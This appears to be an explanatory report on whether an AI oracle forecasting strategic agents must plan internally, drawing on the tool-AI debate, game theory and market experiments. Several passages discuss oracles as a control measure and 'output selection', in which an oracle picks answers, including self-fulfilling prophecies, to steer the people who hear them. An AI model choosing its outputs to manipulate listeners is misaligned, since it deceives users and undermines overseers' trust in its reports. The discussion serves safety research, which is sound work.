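# Whether predicting outcomes among strategic agents requires internal planning

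## What the question asks

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, leaving people to decide what to do with the answers. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined oracles as one way to control a machine more capable than its makers, and found that even this narrow design presents considerable difficulties.

Some questions for an oracle concern only physical things, such as whether a bridge will carry a given load, but many of the questions people most want answered concern other people. The effect of a tariff depends on how trading partners respond, and the effect of a price cut depends on competitors. These are strategic agents, meaning that they choose their actions based on what they expect others to do. A good forecast has to predict the choices they reach by thinking ahead. The question is whether an oracle can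 predict those choices without doing the same kind of thinking itself.

In this debate, planning means comparing possible courses of action by their expected results and choosing one according to a goal. Search does this step by step, taking an option, working out where it leads, scoring the result, and moving on to the next. A chess program that looks many moves ahead is searching. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, contrasts this with a program that has learned the video game Pong by trial and error. The Pong program can play well without planning. It may have no model of what happens if the paddle moves, and may just repeat whatever won last time.

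People can ask an oracle two kinds of question. A descriptive query asks what will happen, including "what happens if I do A". A prescriptive query asks which action to take to reach a stated goal. The predictor, the part of the system that handles descriptive queries, assigns probabilities to outcomes given a situation and an action. Prescriptive queries seem to also need a part that chooses the action. An oracle that answers only descriptive queries therefore seems not to need any goal-directed machinery. This is attractive because Arbital traces most of the behaviour that safety researchers fear, such as resisting shutdown or deceiving programmers, to systems that choose actions by their consequences. But if the predictor has to plan in order to forecast what planners will do, limiting an oracle to descriptive queries is less attractive than it seems.

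### Karnofsky's program and Yudkowsky's reply

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for systems that only inform. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised a small research charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute had ignored the difference between an "agent" and a "tool". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user a summary of the action, its probable effects along the way and other actions that score well. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best one and leaves the user to drive.

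Karnofsky did not call his tool an oracle. He had seen that word used for a hostile agent locked in a box, or for an agent carefully built to want to be helpful, and he thought a tool had no wants. The broad definition above covers anything that only answers questions, so it includes his tool.

The program behind the proposal is a year older. Karnofsky wrote it in an email of 18 May 2011 to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, and their correspondence is public as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). With the notation simplified, it runs:

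```
goal = understand(what the user asked for)
for each action in the list of possible actions:
    outcome = prediction_function(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if score is the best so far: keep action
report(kept action)
```

Five days earlier he had sent Tallinn an even shorter program. Its two lines feed the data and one hypothetical action to the prediction function and print the result, which answers a descriptive query. The longer program calls the same function in a loop over actions to answer a prescriptive query.

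Karnofsky remarked that only the prediction function needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do. When he asked which part worried Tallinn, Tallinn named that function. In June Tallinn added that predicting a world full of intelligent agents did not seem to him any simpler than programming. Karnofsky replied that very precise prediction of people might be impossible at any level of intelligence, since people cannot predict an insect precisely either. He described the function as a calculation modelled on the human one and run on better hardware. Neither of them said how the calculation would produce the agents' decisions.

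Eliezer Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He quoted the program and objected first to its loop over all possible actions. Google Maps does not check every possible route, and no general system could check every possible action, so it would need a method that finds a fairly good option while looking at few of them. Choosing among options remains hard even when the outcome of each can be predicted perfectly. Anyone can calculate exactly where a given sequence of turns will leave a Rubik's Cube, for example, yet by Yudkowsky's account it took researchers some thirty years to establish that twenty moves are always enough and sometimes necessary.

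Yudkowsky then identified four components of the design that he called "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they work. The first determines what the user wants. The second is a model of the world, which the system uses to predict the consequences of actions. The third plans by selecting a good action without trying every option, and the fourth explains the result to the user.

The planning in that list is done on the user's behalf, in the part of the system where Karnofsky had put his loop. The question about strategic agents concerns the world-model. If the world contains rival firms, ministries and other AI systems, the world-model has to predict their decisions, which are themselves the product of planning. Neither *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* nor Karnofsky's program specifies how that component works internally, so a reader could accept everything in both texts and still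 not know whether the prediction function contains a planner.

By 2016, when he wrote Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky still saw some potential in tools but a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. He thought reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what works, might make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning seemed to make a system's inner workings very hard to interpret. Both reasons concern how engineers build systems, so they don't change the question about the prediction function.

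### Two firms and a price cut

A small case shows what a prediction function might have to do. Two firms sell competing products that cost them nothing to make. Each firm's sales are

q = 12 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price).

Both charge 6, so both sell 6 units and earn 36. One of them asks an oracle: "What happens if I cut to 5?"

A predictor that holds everything else fixed leaves the rival at 6. The firm then sells 12 − 10 + 6 = 8 units and earns 40, which is 4 more than today, so the cut looks like a good idea. But the rival has a say in this. It has just lost customers, and it can change its own price. Here is what various replies would earn each side:

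| Rival's new price | Rival's profit | Profit of the firm that cut to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.00 | 30.00 | 40.00 |
| 5.00 | 35.00 | 35.00 |
| 4.50 | 36.00 | 32.50 |
| 4.25 | 36.125 | 31.25 |
| 4.00 | 36.00 | 30.00 |

The rival does best at 4.25. That price is its best response, the action that serves its goal best given what the other firm does. The firm that made the cut ends up with 31.25, almost 5 less than it earns now, and the advice that follows from the forecast has changed sign. (The forecast does not even need to be exact. The cut loses money if the rival ends up anywhere below 5.20, so a predictor that knew only "the rival will roughly match me" would get the sign right.)

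The comparison with 36 assumes that the rival keeps its price at 6, but the rival's best response to 6 is 4.50. Both firms can stay at 6 only as long as each refrains from undercutting the other, perhaps for fear of starting a price war. If the rival were about to re-optimise anyway, the firm would earn 27 by staying at 6 and would do better to cut to 5. So the predictor needs to know both what the rival wants and what would make it change its price. When both firms charge 4, each earns 32 and neither can gain by changing its price alone. Economists call such a pair of prices an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'.

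It would be natural to conclude that the oracle had to plan on the rival's behalf. Someone who reads down the middle column of the table and stops at the largest number is doing exactly that. But the table is unnecessary. When the firm charges p and the rival charges r, the rival earns r × (12 − 2r + p), and a line of calculus puts the peak of that expression at r = (12 + p)/4. Set p to 5 and the formula gives 4.25. A predictor that stores the formula does one addition and one division. It generates no options, scores none and compares none. The rival's choice had to enter the forecast somehow, or the answer would have been wrong by 8.75. That is a long way from showing that search had to enter it. (Whether the formula survives a change in the rival's costs is a separate matter.)

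### Three claims that need separating

People who say that an oracle must have planning inside it can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the predictor represents other agents' plans, so that something in it stands for a rival's aim, its options, or just its likely move. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of programs that build models of other agents, lists reasoning about others' goals, beliefs and decisions among the things a general AI will evidently need. In the pricing case, the formula represents the rival's plans in this sense, and so does a single stored line that puts the rival's price at 4.25 whenever a competitor goes to 5. It is hard to see how a predictor could forecast the rival accurately with less.

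They may mean that the predictor computes those plans by search. This is called modelled planning, which is planning done inside a predictor for an agent it is predicting, using that agent's goal. A predictor that ran down the middle column would be doing this, selecting whatever maximised the rival's profit. Neither the profit of the firm that asked nor any aim of the oracle's own would affect the selection.

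It is easy to assume, without noticing, that a system which represents a process also computes it. Arbital says that an AI which imitates a human who reasons from consequences "must be representing consequentialism inside itself somewhere". That seems right, but "representing" can mean either storing a formula or running a search, and much of the answer depends on which of the two a capable predictor would use.

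This report also sets aside the planning a system does to decide what to think about. Hubinger and colleagues point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a system asked to predict tomorrow's posts on an internet forum cannot model the entire world, so it has to be selective. They consider such planning probably necessary for any competent predictor, and they may well be right. But forecasting rain would require it as much as predicting a price war would, so it isn't specific to strategic agents.

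The remaining claim is that the oracle engages in output selection, meaning that it chooses which prediction to give based on the effects of giving it. Suppose the oracle answers "31.25" because the firm will then leave its price alone, and a quiet market is easier to forecast. The number is correct, but the oracle's reason for giving it has nothing to do with the rival. Karnofsky denies output selection when he says that a tool has no reason to trick anyone. Tallinn suggests, in Karnofsky and Tallinn, that an oracle might have an implicit goal of maximising the probability that its answer is true. That goal would give it a reason to select outputs, since one way to make an answer true is to influence the person who hears it.

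Karnofsky and Yudkowsky discussed this in 2012 in the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky sketched a program that would print a plan and answer questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" by a fixed procedure with no goal of its own. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could answer usefully, because every action has an enormous number of effects and a useful answer includes the ones the listener cares about. If one plan for rescuing a grandmother from a fire destroys her music collection and another does not, the oracle has to pick out that difference as worth mentioning. He also suspected that talking to people at all may involve choosing statements according to how listeners will interpret them. This argument is about how to report a forecast, so it would apply equally to an oracle that got 4.25 from a formula.

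Output selection can also arise when the oracle is trying only to be right. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that makes it fail, while a forecast that the bank is sound may keep depositors calm. Each prediction is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it, so the oracle cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. Bengio and colleagues note in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that even a purely predictive system may in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to provide.

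How far this happens depends partly on design. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that is explicitly an agent, whose only type of action is to display text as its answer. It picks the text that scores best as a prediction, but the score comes from an imagined world in which people see a blank screen, so the oracle cannot gain by picking an answer that would make itself come true. This oracle chooses its answer entirely by optimisation, whatever the underlying predictor does.

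By definition, neither modelled planning nor output selection implies the other. A predictor could search through the rival's prices and print 31.25 without choosing that answer for its effect on what the firm does next. A predictor that contained only the formula (12 + p)/4 could be part of a program that selects its answers for their effect on people's behaviour.

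## The view that predicting planners requires planning

Some AI safety writers think an oracle cannot avoid modelled planning. They argue that to forecast a capable agent, a predictor has to work out which actions would serve that agent's goal, and that a machine that can do this is nearly a planner. The fullest statement of this argument is in a 2016 comment thread, although nobody there defended it without reservations.

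The thread is in the comments on *Notes from a conversation on act-based and goal-directed systems*, a post by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the charity Karnofsky had criticised, since renamed). The conversation was about a proposal by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to build "act-based" systems, which take the individual actions a human overseer would approve of instead of pursuing some distant goal. Such a system has to predict its overseer, who makes plans, so the proposal faces the same difficulty as an oracle that has to forecast a price war.

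In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a wiki page of notes on the debate, IssaRice quotes the claim that started the thread, which is that anything able to predict a human in a room "is using some kind of consequentialist machinery internally", meaning that it contains a planner. The page also quotes an unattributed complaint from a related discussion that people who expect an AI to handle hard questions "by modeling humans" may only be hiding those questions in whatever does the modelling.

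In the same post, Taylor then inferred that people probably need to understand consequentialist reasoning before they can build such a predictor. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, asked why consequentialists are different, since engineers presumably expect to build predictors that cover a wide variety of systems without first understanding every interesting kind. *All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies*, a forum's index of his posts there, contains the exchange.

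### Two answers to Dewey

Taylor answered by paraphrasing her colleague Nate Soares, who argued that anyone who says a machine will predict people's plans should explain why it would succeed. The machine could learn a physical model of the person and simulate it, but that would take far too much computation. More plausibly, it would watch the person, infer their goal, and use its own planning ability to work out how to pursue that goal. In that case, confidence in the forecasts requires some understanding of how the machine plans. Researchers who study planning have unsolved problems, including in decision theory (the study of how an agent ought to choose), and the machine would have to overcome some of the same ones.

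Taylor had also asked Soares about computer vision, where networks that nobody designed in detail do well. Soares thought vision was the easier problem. It needs no serial thought, so a network with a fixed number of layers can do it, and people solve it with something like a neural network. Misidentifying an object is also much less dangerous than planning towards the wrong goal.

Christiano said he was partly thinking out loud in his answer. He wrote that people use something vaguely consequentialist on hard problems of every kind, since they have to decide which strategy to try, what to attend to and what to ignore. He was unsure which prediction problems need this. He recalled a suggestion from "Ilya" that engineers can directly train a network to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, which doesn't cover tasks that take longer. But he called the behaviour of an intelligent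 agent "in some sense a 'universal' example" of something hard to predict without consequentialism.

The word "universal" fits because agents can work on almost any problem. Suppose an expert starts a new Sudoku that has exactly one solution. Anyone who correctly predicts every digit the expert will write has solved the puzzle. If the expert then designs a bridge or looks for a loophole in a contract, predicting the details requires working through those problems too. Christiano concluded that needing "just" a predictor does not necessarily make the problem simpler if the predictor has to cover intelligent agents. This matters for Karnofsky's program, which relied on such a predictor.

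Christiano thought the argument was mostly right. He added that leaving planning out of the design could make matters worse, because training would probably produce it anyway, in a form that nobody understood. He disagreed with Soares and Yudkowsky about what safety researchers should work on as a result. Taylor was less sure of the argument, writing at one point that she was "not completely sold" on it and was trying to put it in its strongest form.

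Dewey was not persuaded by the paraphrase of Soares. He thought a model that fell far short of his full brain could approximately predict most of his behaviour. He expected machine learning to produce such models without anyone adding planning by hand, just as nobody would have to add "weather faculties" to a system that learns to predict weather. Taylor accepted much of this. She thought a neural Turing machine (a neural network with a memory it can read and write) could probably learn to plan through training without its makers understanding how.

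That concession narrows the dispute. Dewey's comparison with weather counts against the claim that engineers must understand planning or build it in, but it leaves open whether a successful predictor will contain planning anyway. He later told Christiano he agreed that there was something "somewhat consequentialist" in all kinds of complex computation, but he still doubted that anyone needed better decision theory to get it working reliably.

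### The argument step by step

Nobody in the thread set the argument out in order, but a version that draws on both Soares and Christiano would run like this:

1. What a capable agent does depends on the result of its search for a good action.
2. A predictor that is accurate in situations it has not seen must reach the same result.
3. In general, there is no shorter way to reach it than to look for a good action.
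4. So an accurate predictor contains something that finds good actions for a given goal.
5. Change the goal, and the same component finds good actions for the new one. It is a general planner.

The argument's first step is fairly safe as long as the situation is hard enough for the agent's search to change what it does. If an agent thinks for ten minutes and then does what everyone in its position does, its action is easy to predict without any thinking.

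The argument depends heavily on the demand for accuracy in unseen situations. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One takes the position and the rules and runs minimax, a search that assumes each side will play its best reply. The other looks up its moves in a giant table. If the table lists the right move for every position, nobody can tell the programs apart by watching them play. If the rules then change so that three in a row loses, the minimax program plays well once given the new rules, while the table program still tries to get three in a row. Someone who wanted to predict a perfect player could use either program, and would find out which one they had only after the change. The argument therefore has little force where past records cover every situation that will come up.

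Eliezer Yudkowsky extended this part of the argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), an essay about language models, which learn by predicting the next word of existing text. He pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it, so a system trained on human writing may need more ability than the writers had. One of his examples is a file of paired codes and passwords, where each code is made by scrambling the password next to it. Making the file is easy because scrambling a password is quick. But the code comes first in the file, so a perfect predictor would have to reverse the scrambling to recover the password, which is much harder. Similarly, scientists can write the results section of a paper by running an experiment and reporting what happened, but a perfect predictor would have to work out the results from the earlier sections.

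Predicting a strategic agent may therefore take more ability than the agent has. A minister may spend a month on a decision that a forecaster has to anticipate in an afternoon, with less information. But Yudkowsky's point is about how hard it is to predict perfectly. A language model that cannot recover the password can spread its probabilities over the possible characters and still get credit for the rest of the file. So his argument shows that training could keep rewarding better planning past the human level, but not how much planning a useful forecast needs.

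The argument depends most on the claim that there is no shorter route. The pricing example has a shorter route, because the formula (12 + p)/4 gives the rival's best price without comparing any prices. A defender can fairly reply that somebody had to derive the formula, and that the phrase "in general" allows for cases where a shortcut happens to exist. The argument then depends on how common those cases are among the questions people ask. Hardness results from computer science support the claim for some classes of games, at least in the worst case. The thread's only argument for it is that people solve hard problems by planning.

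The last step also assumes that the goal is a separate input that someone could replace, which is true of the minimax program but not of the pricing formula. Suppose the rival's new owner wants to sell as many units as possible while still earning at least 30. If the other firm charges 5, a planner given this goal would search the prices and choose 2.50, where the rival sells 12 units and earns exactly 30. The formula still gives 4.25, because the aim of maximising profit is built into its algebra. A predictor might have a great deal of competence of this kind, all of it tied to the goals that agents in its training data happened to have. That competence would satisfy the fourth step for those goals without providing a general planner. This arrangement becomes less plausible as the predictor has to cover more varied goals, since it would need separate competence for each.

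### Deciding what to compute

In her next reply to Dewey, Taylor made a different argument that is easily confused with the previous one. When people work on a hard problem, she wrote, they use some thoughts to decide which other thoughts are worth having. For example, a person facing a complicated mathematical question breaks it into parts. A machine predicting the person's answer might also break the question into parts, but if it chooses unhelpful ones, it will make no progress without a huge amount of hardware. Once it chooses well, it is at least as competent a planner as the person, even if its intermediate steps look nothing like theirs.

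Dewey noticed that the discussion had shifted from the claim that predicting planners requires planning, because the predictor has to emulate the planner, to the broader claim that "predicting anything requires some amount of prioritization and decision-making". He was open to discussing the broader claim, but he had asked about the first one.

He was right to separate them. Forecasting rain also requires choosing what to compute, and that planning serves the forecast instead of any rival's profit. Taylor's own example was a weather system that decides to simulate the clouds over an important region. She suggested that a network could learn which simulations are worth running if its makers rewarded it for how much each run improved accuracy, and she thought this sort of primitive planning was probably enough for many applications.

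She thought that how much planning it takes to predict people depends on how long they think. Shallow pattern recognition might in some cases predict what someone will say after a minute. She did not expect primitive planning to be enough for someone doing new research for more than an hour, and she thought the point was clearest for someone who thinks for two weeks. The argument about choosing computations is therefore relevant to strategic agents, since their deliberation can make it much harder for the forecaster to choose what to compute. But it leaves open whether the predictor ever looks for good actions on the agent's behalf, because a system could become very skilled at deciding which records to consult without doing so.

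### Inferring goals with a planner

Soares's account, in which the machine infers the aim and then plans for it, describes a method that cognitive scientists have used. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed it in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) as an account of how people infer goals from behaviour. Inverse planning reverses the usual process of planning from a goal to actions, by starting with the actions and inferring which goal would make them likely.

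Imagine a woman who comes out of a station and may be going to a café or a library. If she wants the café, she takes a step left with probability 0.9. If she wants the library, the probability is 0.2. Before she moves, an observer considers the two goals equally likely. Then she steps left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants the café is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82.

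If the same step probabilities hold at her next move, the chance of another step left is

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77.

Before she moved, the forecast for a step left was 0.55. Observing one step raised it to 0.77, and the observer also learned something about where she will end up.

All of this depends on the 0.9 and the 0.2, which can be computed with a planner but not with Bayes' rule alone. Suppose people prefer short routes but don't always take them, so that each extra step makes a choice a third as likely. The café is straight down the street to the left, so a step left brings her one step closer and a step right takes her one step further away. That difference of two steps makes going left 3 × 3 = 9 times as likely as going right if she is heading for the café, which gives a probability of 0.9. The library is nearer by the right-hand path, but only by about 1.26 steps, because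 a lane connects the two streets. Three to the power 1.26 is about 4, so if she is heading for the library, she is about four times as likely to go right as left, and the probability of going left is 0.2. To get these numbers, the observer has to know the length of the best route to each goal after each possible step, and finding the best route is planning.

The benefit shows when something changes. Say workmen close the street on the left, so that the way to the café is now round by the right and a step left wastes two steps. The planner works out the new route and lowers the 0.9 to 0.1. (It should do so only if the woman knows about the closure. The planner has to use her map of the town, mistakes included.)

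Inverse planning is the clearest working example of a predictor that contains a planner with a replaceable goal. The program runs the same route-finder once with "café" as the goal and once with "library", and a user could enter a third destination. This route-finder is the general planner in the argument's last step. But the method cannot show that a predictor has to work this way. An observer who had watched a thousand people walk to the café could instead have counted that 900 of them went left. Those counts would predict as well as the route-finder until the street closed.

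### Simulation and theory in the philosophy of mind

Philosophers had already debated a similar question about people for years. Jane Heal, Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman defended simulation theory, which holds that we predict others by applying our own reasoning to their premises. On this view, a chess player predicting her opponent's move imagines having his pieces, decides what she would play, and attributes that decision to him instead of acting on it. The rival view, theory-theory, holds that we predict others from a body of knowledge about how beliefs and desires lead to action. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that this knowledge can be tacit, much as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar.

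Heal's case for simulation is close to Christiano's remark about universality. A person's conclusions depend on what they are thinking about. A theory of engineers that could predict an engineer's conclusions about a bridge would have to contain what engineers know about bridges, and the same goes for every other subject people think about. It seems far easier to predict the engineer's conclusions by thinking about the bridge oneself than by building such a theory.

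Stich and Nichols replied with cases in which people predict others badly. If I predict you by using a decision-making system like yours, my forecast should reflect your quirks, even the ones I have never heard of. Yet the results of psychology experiments often surprise people. For example, they don't expect someone to demand more money for a lottery ticket merely because he picked it himself. This is easy to explain if people predict others using a theory that is mistaken. A simulation theorist can say that the observer fed the wrong premises into the simulation, but that reply could excuse almost any failure, so it is less convincing.

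Even if theory-theory is correct, oracles might still need internal planning. To forecast a planner in a new situation, a tacit theory must predict which action someone with given beliefs and desires will take. If it does so by describing how people compare options, then applying the theory means comparing the options. The observer would then be using a planner, though not the one she uses for her own decisions. Theory-theory supports the view that prediction doesn't require modelled planning only if the theory consists of rules that map situations to actions without comparing options.

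Evidence that people predict others by simulating their planning would not settle the question either. People can already plan because they have to plan their own lives, and applying that ability to another person's beliefs and goals takes little extra effort. An oracle built only to predict may have no planner to reuse. It would have to develop one during training because planning improved its forecasts, and the two sides disagree about whether planning is the most efficient way to improve them.

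### Good plans for the wrong goal

If a predictor works as Soares described, it can fail by planning badly or by being mistaken about the goal. Taylor gave the example of a machine that is very good at planning but only mediocre at working out what people want, though she said this was not necessarily the most likely problem. She told Dewey that such a machine might predict plans well throughout training and then occasionally produce a plan optimised for the wrong objective.

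Training could miss the fault. If the café has a bakery next door, people walking to either one take the same steps until they reach the doors. A predictor that has mistaken one goal for the other predicts those steps correctly, so its makers have no reason to correct it. More data helps only if it includes walks on which the two goals lead to different steps.

Assuming the wrong goal also leads to different errors than planning badly. A predictor that plans badly for the right goal might put the rival's price at 4.00 or 4.50, close to the true 4.25. One that plans perfectly but wrongly assumes the rival wants to sell as many units as possible would put it at 2.50, and would lead the firm to expect 22.50 instead of 31.25. Nothing in that forecast would look like a mistake, because 2.50 is a skilful choice for a rival with that goal.

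Dewey asked whether this was simply a worry about inaccurate predictions. Taylor's answer was that a very accurate predictor would be safe, while one that was only somewhat accurate might not be. She expected that a machine with a realistic amount of computing power could fall into that middle range. (At the extreme, she wrote, it might contain something that chose its predictions to suit a purpose of its own, which goes beyond modelled planning.)

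The harm from such an error depends on the question. A firm that receives a wrong forecast of its rival's price loses some money. Taylor had in mind a machine that predicts the plan a person would produce after thinking for a very long time. This machine answers a descriptive question with a plan, and its readers may be unable to check which goal the plan serves before they carry it out.

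## The view that regularities are enough

Some people who doubt that an oracle needs a planner think that records of past behavior are enough. These records show what agents did, such as the prices a firm set, but not the planning behind it. On this view, an oracle could learn from them how firms, voters or ministries tend to act without working out what any of them was trying to achieve.

### A line through past prices

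Take the two firms again, and suppose the rival also sells in four other towns. Costs and demand are the same there, but in each town the rival faces a different competitor and resets its price whenever that competitor moves. The oracle has these records:

| Competitor's price | Rival's price |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 3.90 |
| 6 | 4.60 |
| 7 | 4.70 |

The prices are slightly irregular because the rival's managers round numbers and make small mistakes. Least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line to scattered points, gives

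rival's price = 3 + 0.25 × (competitor's price).

For a competitor that charges 5, the line gives 4.25, which is exactly the rival's best response. It is the same line as the formula (12 + p)/4, but this time nobody did any calculus. The fitting procedure contains no costs, customers or profits, and it would run in the same way if the two columns held rainfall and river levels. This weakens the reply that somebody had to derive the formula. The rival's managers solved the problem four times, and the predictor only needed their answers. (With more records, it could also learn how often the rival responds to a price cut at all.)

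A short forum post, *more on predicting agents*, describes the general case, in which an agent's actions follow a polynomial of degree k (the highest power in the formula). A predictor that can represent polynomials of a higher degree can in principle predict the agent perfectly, while one limited to a lower degree will usually get some cases wrong. The rival's line has degree 1, so two exact observations would have been enough to find it. According to the post, a predictor needs observations and enough capacity to model the agent, and neither requirement involves what the agent wants.

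One reader of the post pointed out that many physical systems become unpredictable beyond a certain point, however good the model. Another noted that strategic agents sometimes have a reason to act randomly. In rock paper scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to play each move a third of the time. But this is not an argument for modelled planning, because a predictor that solves the game and one that counts past moves will both put the chance of "rock" at one third.

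Capacity is a more serious problem. An expert Sudoku solver also follows a fixed rule from what she sees to what she writes, but nobody could recover it by fitting a curve to four solved puzzles. Prices are easy to learn here because demand is linear and only the competitor's price varies. So the argument works for decisions that come up often and depend in a simple way on a few things, as long as conditions stay much the same.

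### Guessing two thirds of the average

The rival in this example always sets a price close to its best one. Real people often stop reasoning long before they get that close to their best choice, so a predictor that works out the best choice perfectly may predict them badly.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment with a guessing game, reported in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995). Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The average cannot exceed 100, so two thirds of it cannot exceed 66.7, and guessing higher than that never helps. If everyone sees this, the average cannot exceed 66.7, and there is no reason to guess above 44.4. Repeating the argument eliminates every number except 0, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

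Level-k models describe people who reason about each other for a limited number of steps. A level-0 player ignores the others and either guesses at random or picks the middle number, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0, so her best response is two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22.2. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows.

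It is a bit odd to assume that every player thinks all the others are exactly one level below her. Cognitive hierarchy models let her expect a mixture of all the lower levels. Suppose a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

Nagel seated 15 to 18 people at a time in a large classroom, far enough apart that they could not talk, and paid 20 marks (about $13) to the winner of each round. Sixty-seven people played the two-thirds version. In the first round their average guess was 36.73, so the target was about 24.5. Nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were near 33.3 (the first step) or 22.2 (the second), and at most a tenth were at the third step or beyond.

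Here is how each level of reasoning compares with those results:

| Reasoning | Guess | Distance from the average guess (36.7) | Distance from the target (24.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 50.0 | 13.3 | 25.5 |
| Level 1 | 33.3 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| Level 2 | 22.2 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| Level 3 | 14.8 | 21.9 | 9.7 |
| Equilibrium | 0.0 | 36.7 | 24.5 |

A predictor that solved the game and expected everyone to play the solution would have missed the average by 36.7, a larger error than if it had assumed that people guess at random. Stopping after one step of reasoning gives the best forecast of the average, although a player who wanted the prize should have stopped after two.

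Better planning would not have fixed this. A perfect planner who knew the crowd would have guessed about 24, because 0 is the right answer only if everyone else chooses 0 too. She needs to know how far the others will think, and she cannot deduce that from the rules. IssaRice quotes a suggestion from the other side of the debate that a predictor might model a person as "an approximately rational consequentialist agent". In this game, the forecast depends almost entirely on how closely people approximate rationality, which has to be learned from data.

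Nagel also ran the game with one half and with four thirds in place of two thirds. A simple rule, that people on average guess 50 times the fraction, predicts averages of 25, 33.3 and 66.7 for the three versions. The actual averages were 27.05, 36.73 and 60.12, so the rule was never wrong by more than 7. (It looks good partly because it was chosen after seeing the results.)

The equilibrium becomes a better prediction with practice. Each group played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each one. By the last round, the averages in the four two-thirds sessions had fallen to 16.7, 3.2, 8.3 and 8.7. But players did not think more steps ahead. Nagel found that the most common guess was still about two steps below the previous round's average, which she treated as the new starting point. Multiplying the third-round average by 4/9 (two thirds applied twice) would have given forecasts of 9.0,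 4.4, 7.4 and 7.4, which are closer than the equilibrium of 0 in all four sessions.

All of this evidence comes from people playing an unfamiliar game for small prizes. A central bank deciding how to respond to a currency crisis has more time and more at stake, so it may well think further ahead, though we can't infer from the experiment how much further.

### Markets full of random traders

Sometimes the rules of an institution largely determine the result, whatever its members are thinking. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Gode and Sunder tested this by replacing the people in an experimental market with programs that bid at random.

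The market was a double auction, in which buyers make bids, sellers make offers, and a trade happens when a bid and an offer meet. Each buyer had a value for the good and each seller had a cost. Some of the programs could bid or ask any amount at random. Others chose at random within a budget constraint, so a buyer never bid more than its value and a seller never asked for less than its cost.

Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gains as a share of the maximum possible. The budget constraint alone brought efficiency close to 100%. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and does not depend on the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

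A toy market shows how random bidding can do so well. Ann values a good at 10 and Bob values it at 6. Carl can supply one unit at a cost of 2 and Dora can supply one at a cost of 8. The largest possible total gain is 8, which occurs if Ann buys from Carl and the other two don't trade. If Bob buys from Carl and Ann buys from Dora instead, the gains are 4 and 2, so efficiency is 6/8, or 75%.

A random buyer now meets a random seller, and this repeats until no more trades are possible. The buyer bids a random amount from 0 up to her value, the seller asks for a random amount from his cost up to 12, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Ann and Carl trade 32% of the time when they meet, Bob and Carl 13%, Ann and Dora 5%, and Bob and Dora never. The pair with the most to gain tends to trade first because it can agree on the widest range of prices. Ann and Carl make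 the first trade about 64% of the time, and average efficiency is 91%.

Without the budget constraint, all four would eventually trade. Their total gain would always be 16 − 10 = 6, for an efficiency of 75%. The constraint therefore accounts for the whole increase from 75% to 91%. An oracle could forecast the 91% from the values, the costs and the rules, without predicting anyone's strategy.

The later paper *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (Gode and Sunder, 1997) again attributed high efficiency to the observable rules of a market, provided that individuals stay within them. That condition matters because nothing in an ordinary shop stops people from paying more for something than it is worth to them. The budget constraint therefore arguably gives the "zero-intelligence" traders a little good sense, since they never make a loss even though they don't try to make a profit.

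The result is also less reliable for prices than for efficiency. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price among random traders can be far from the equilibrium price. They could calculate the gap in advance from the probabilities. ZIP, a slightly more capable program that adapts its bids to what happens in the market, does reach the equilibrium price, so a little intelligence seems to matter.

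Even the efficiency figure depends on details of the auction. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a successful replication, but also reports that the results depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading rules. In *A re-examination of the “zero is enough” hypothesis*, Brandouy, Corelli and colleagues (2012) found that random traders can qualitatively reproduce the statistical patterns that financial markets tend to share, but have no quantitative predictive power.

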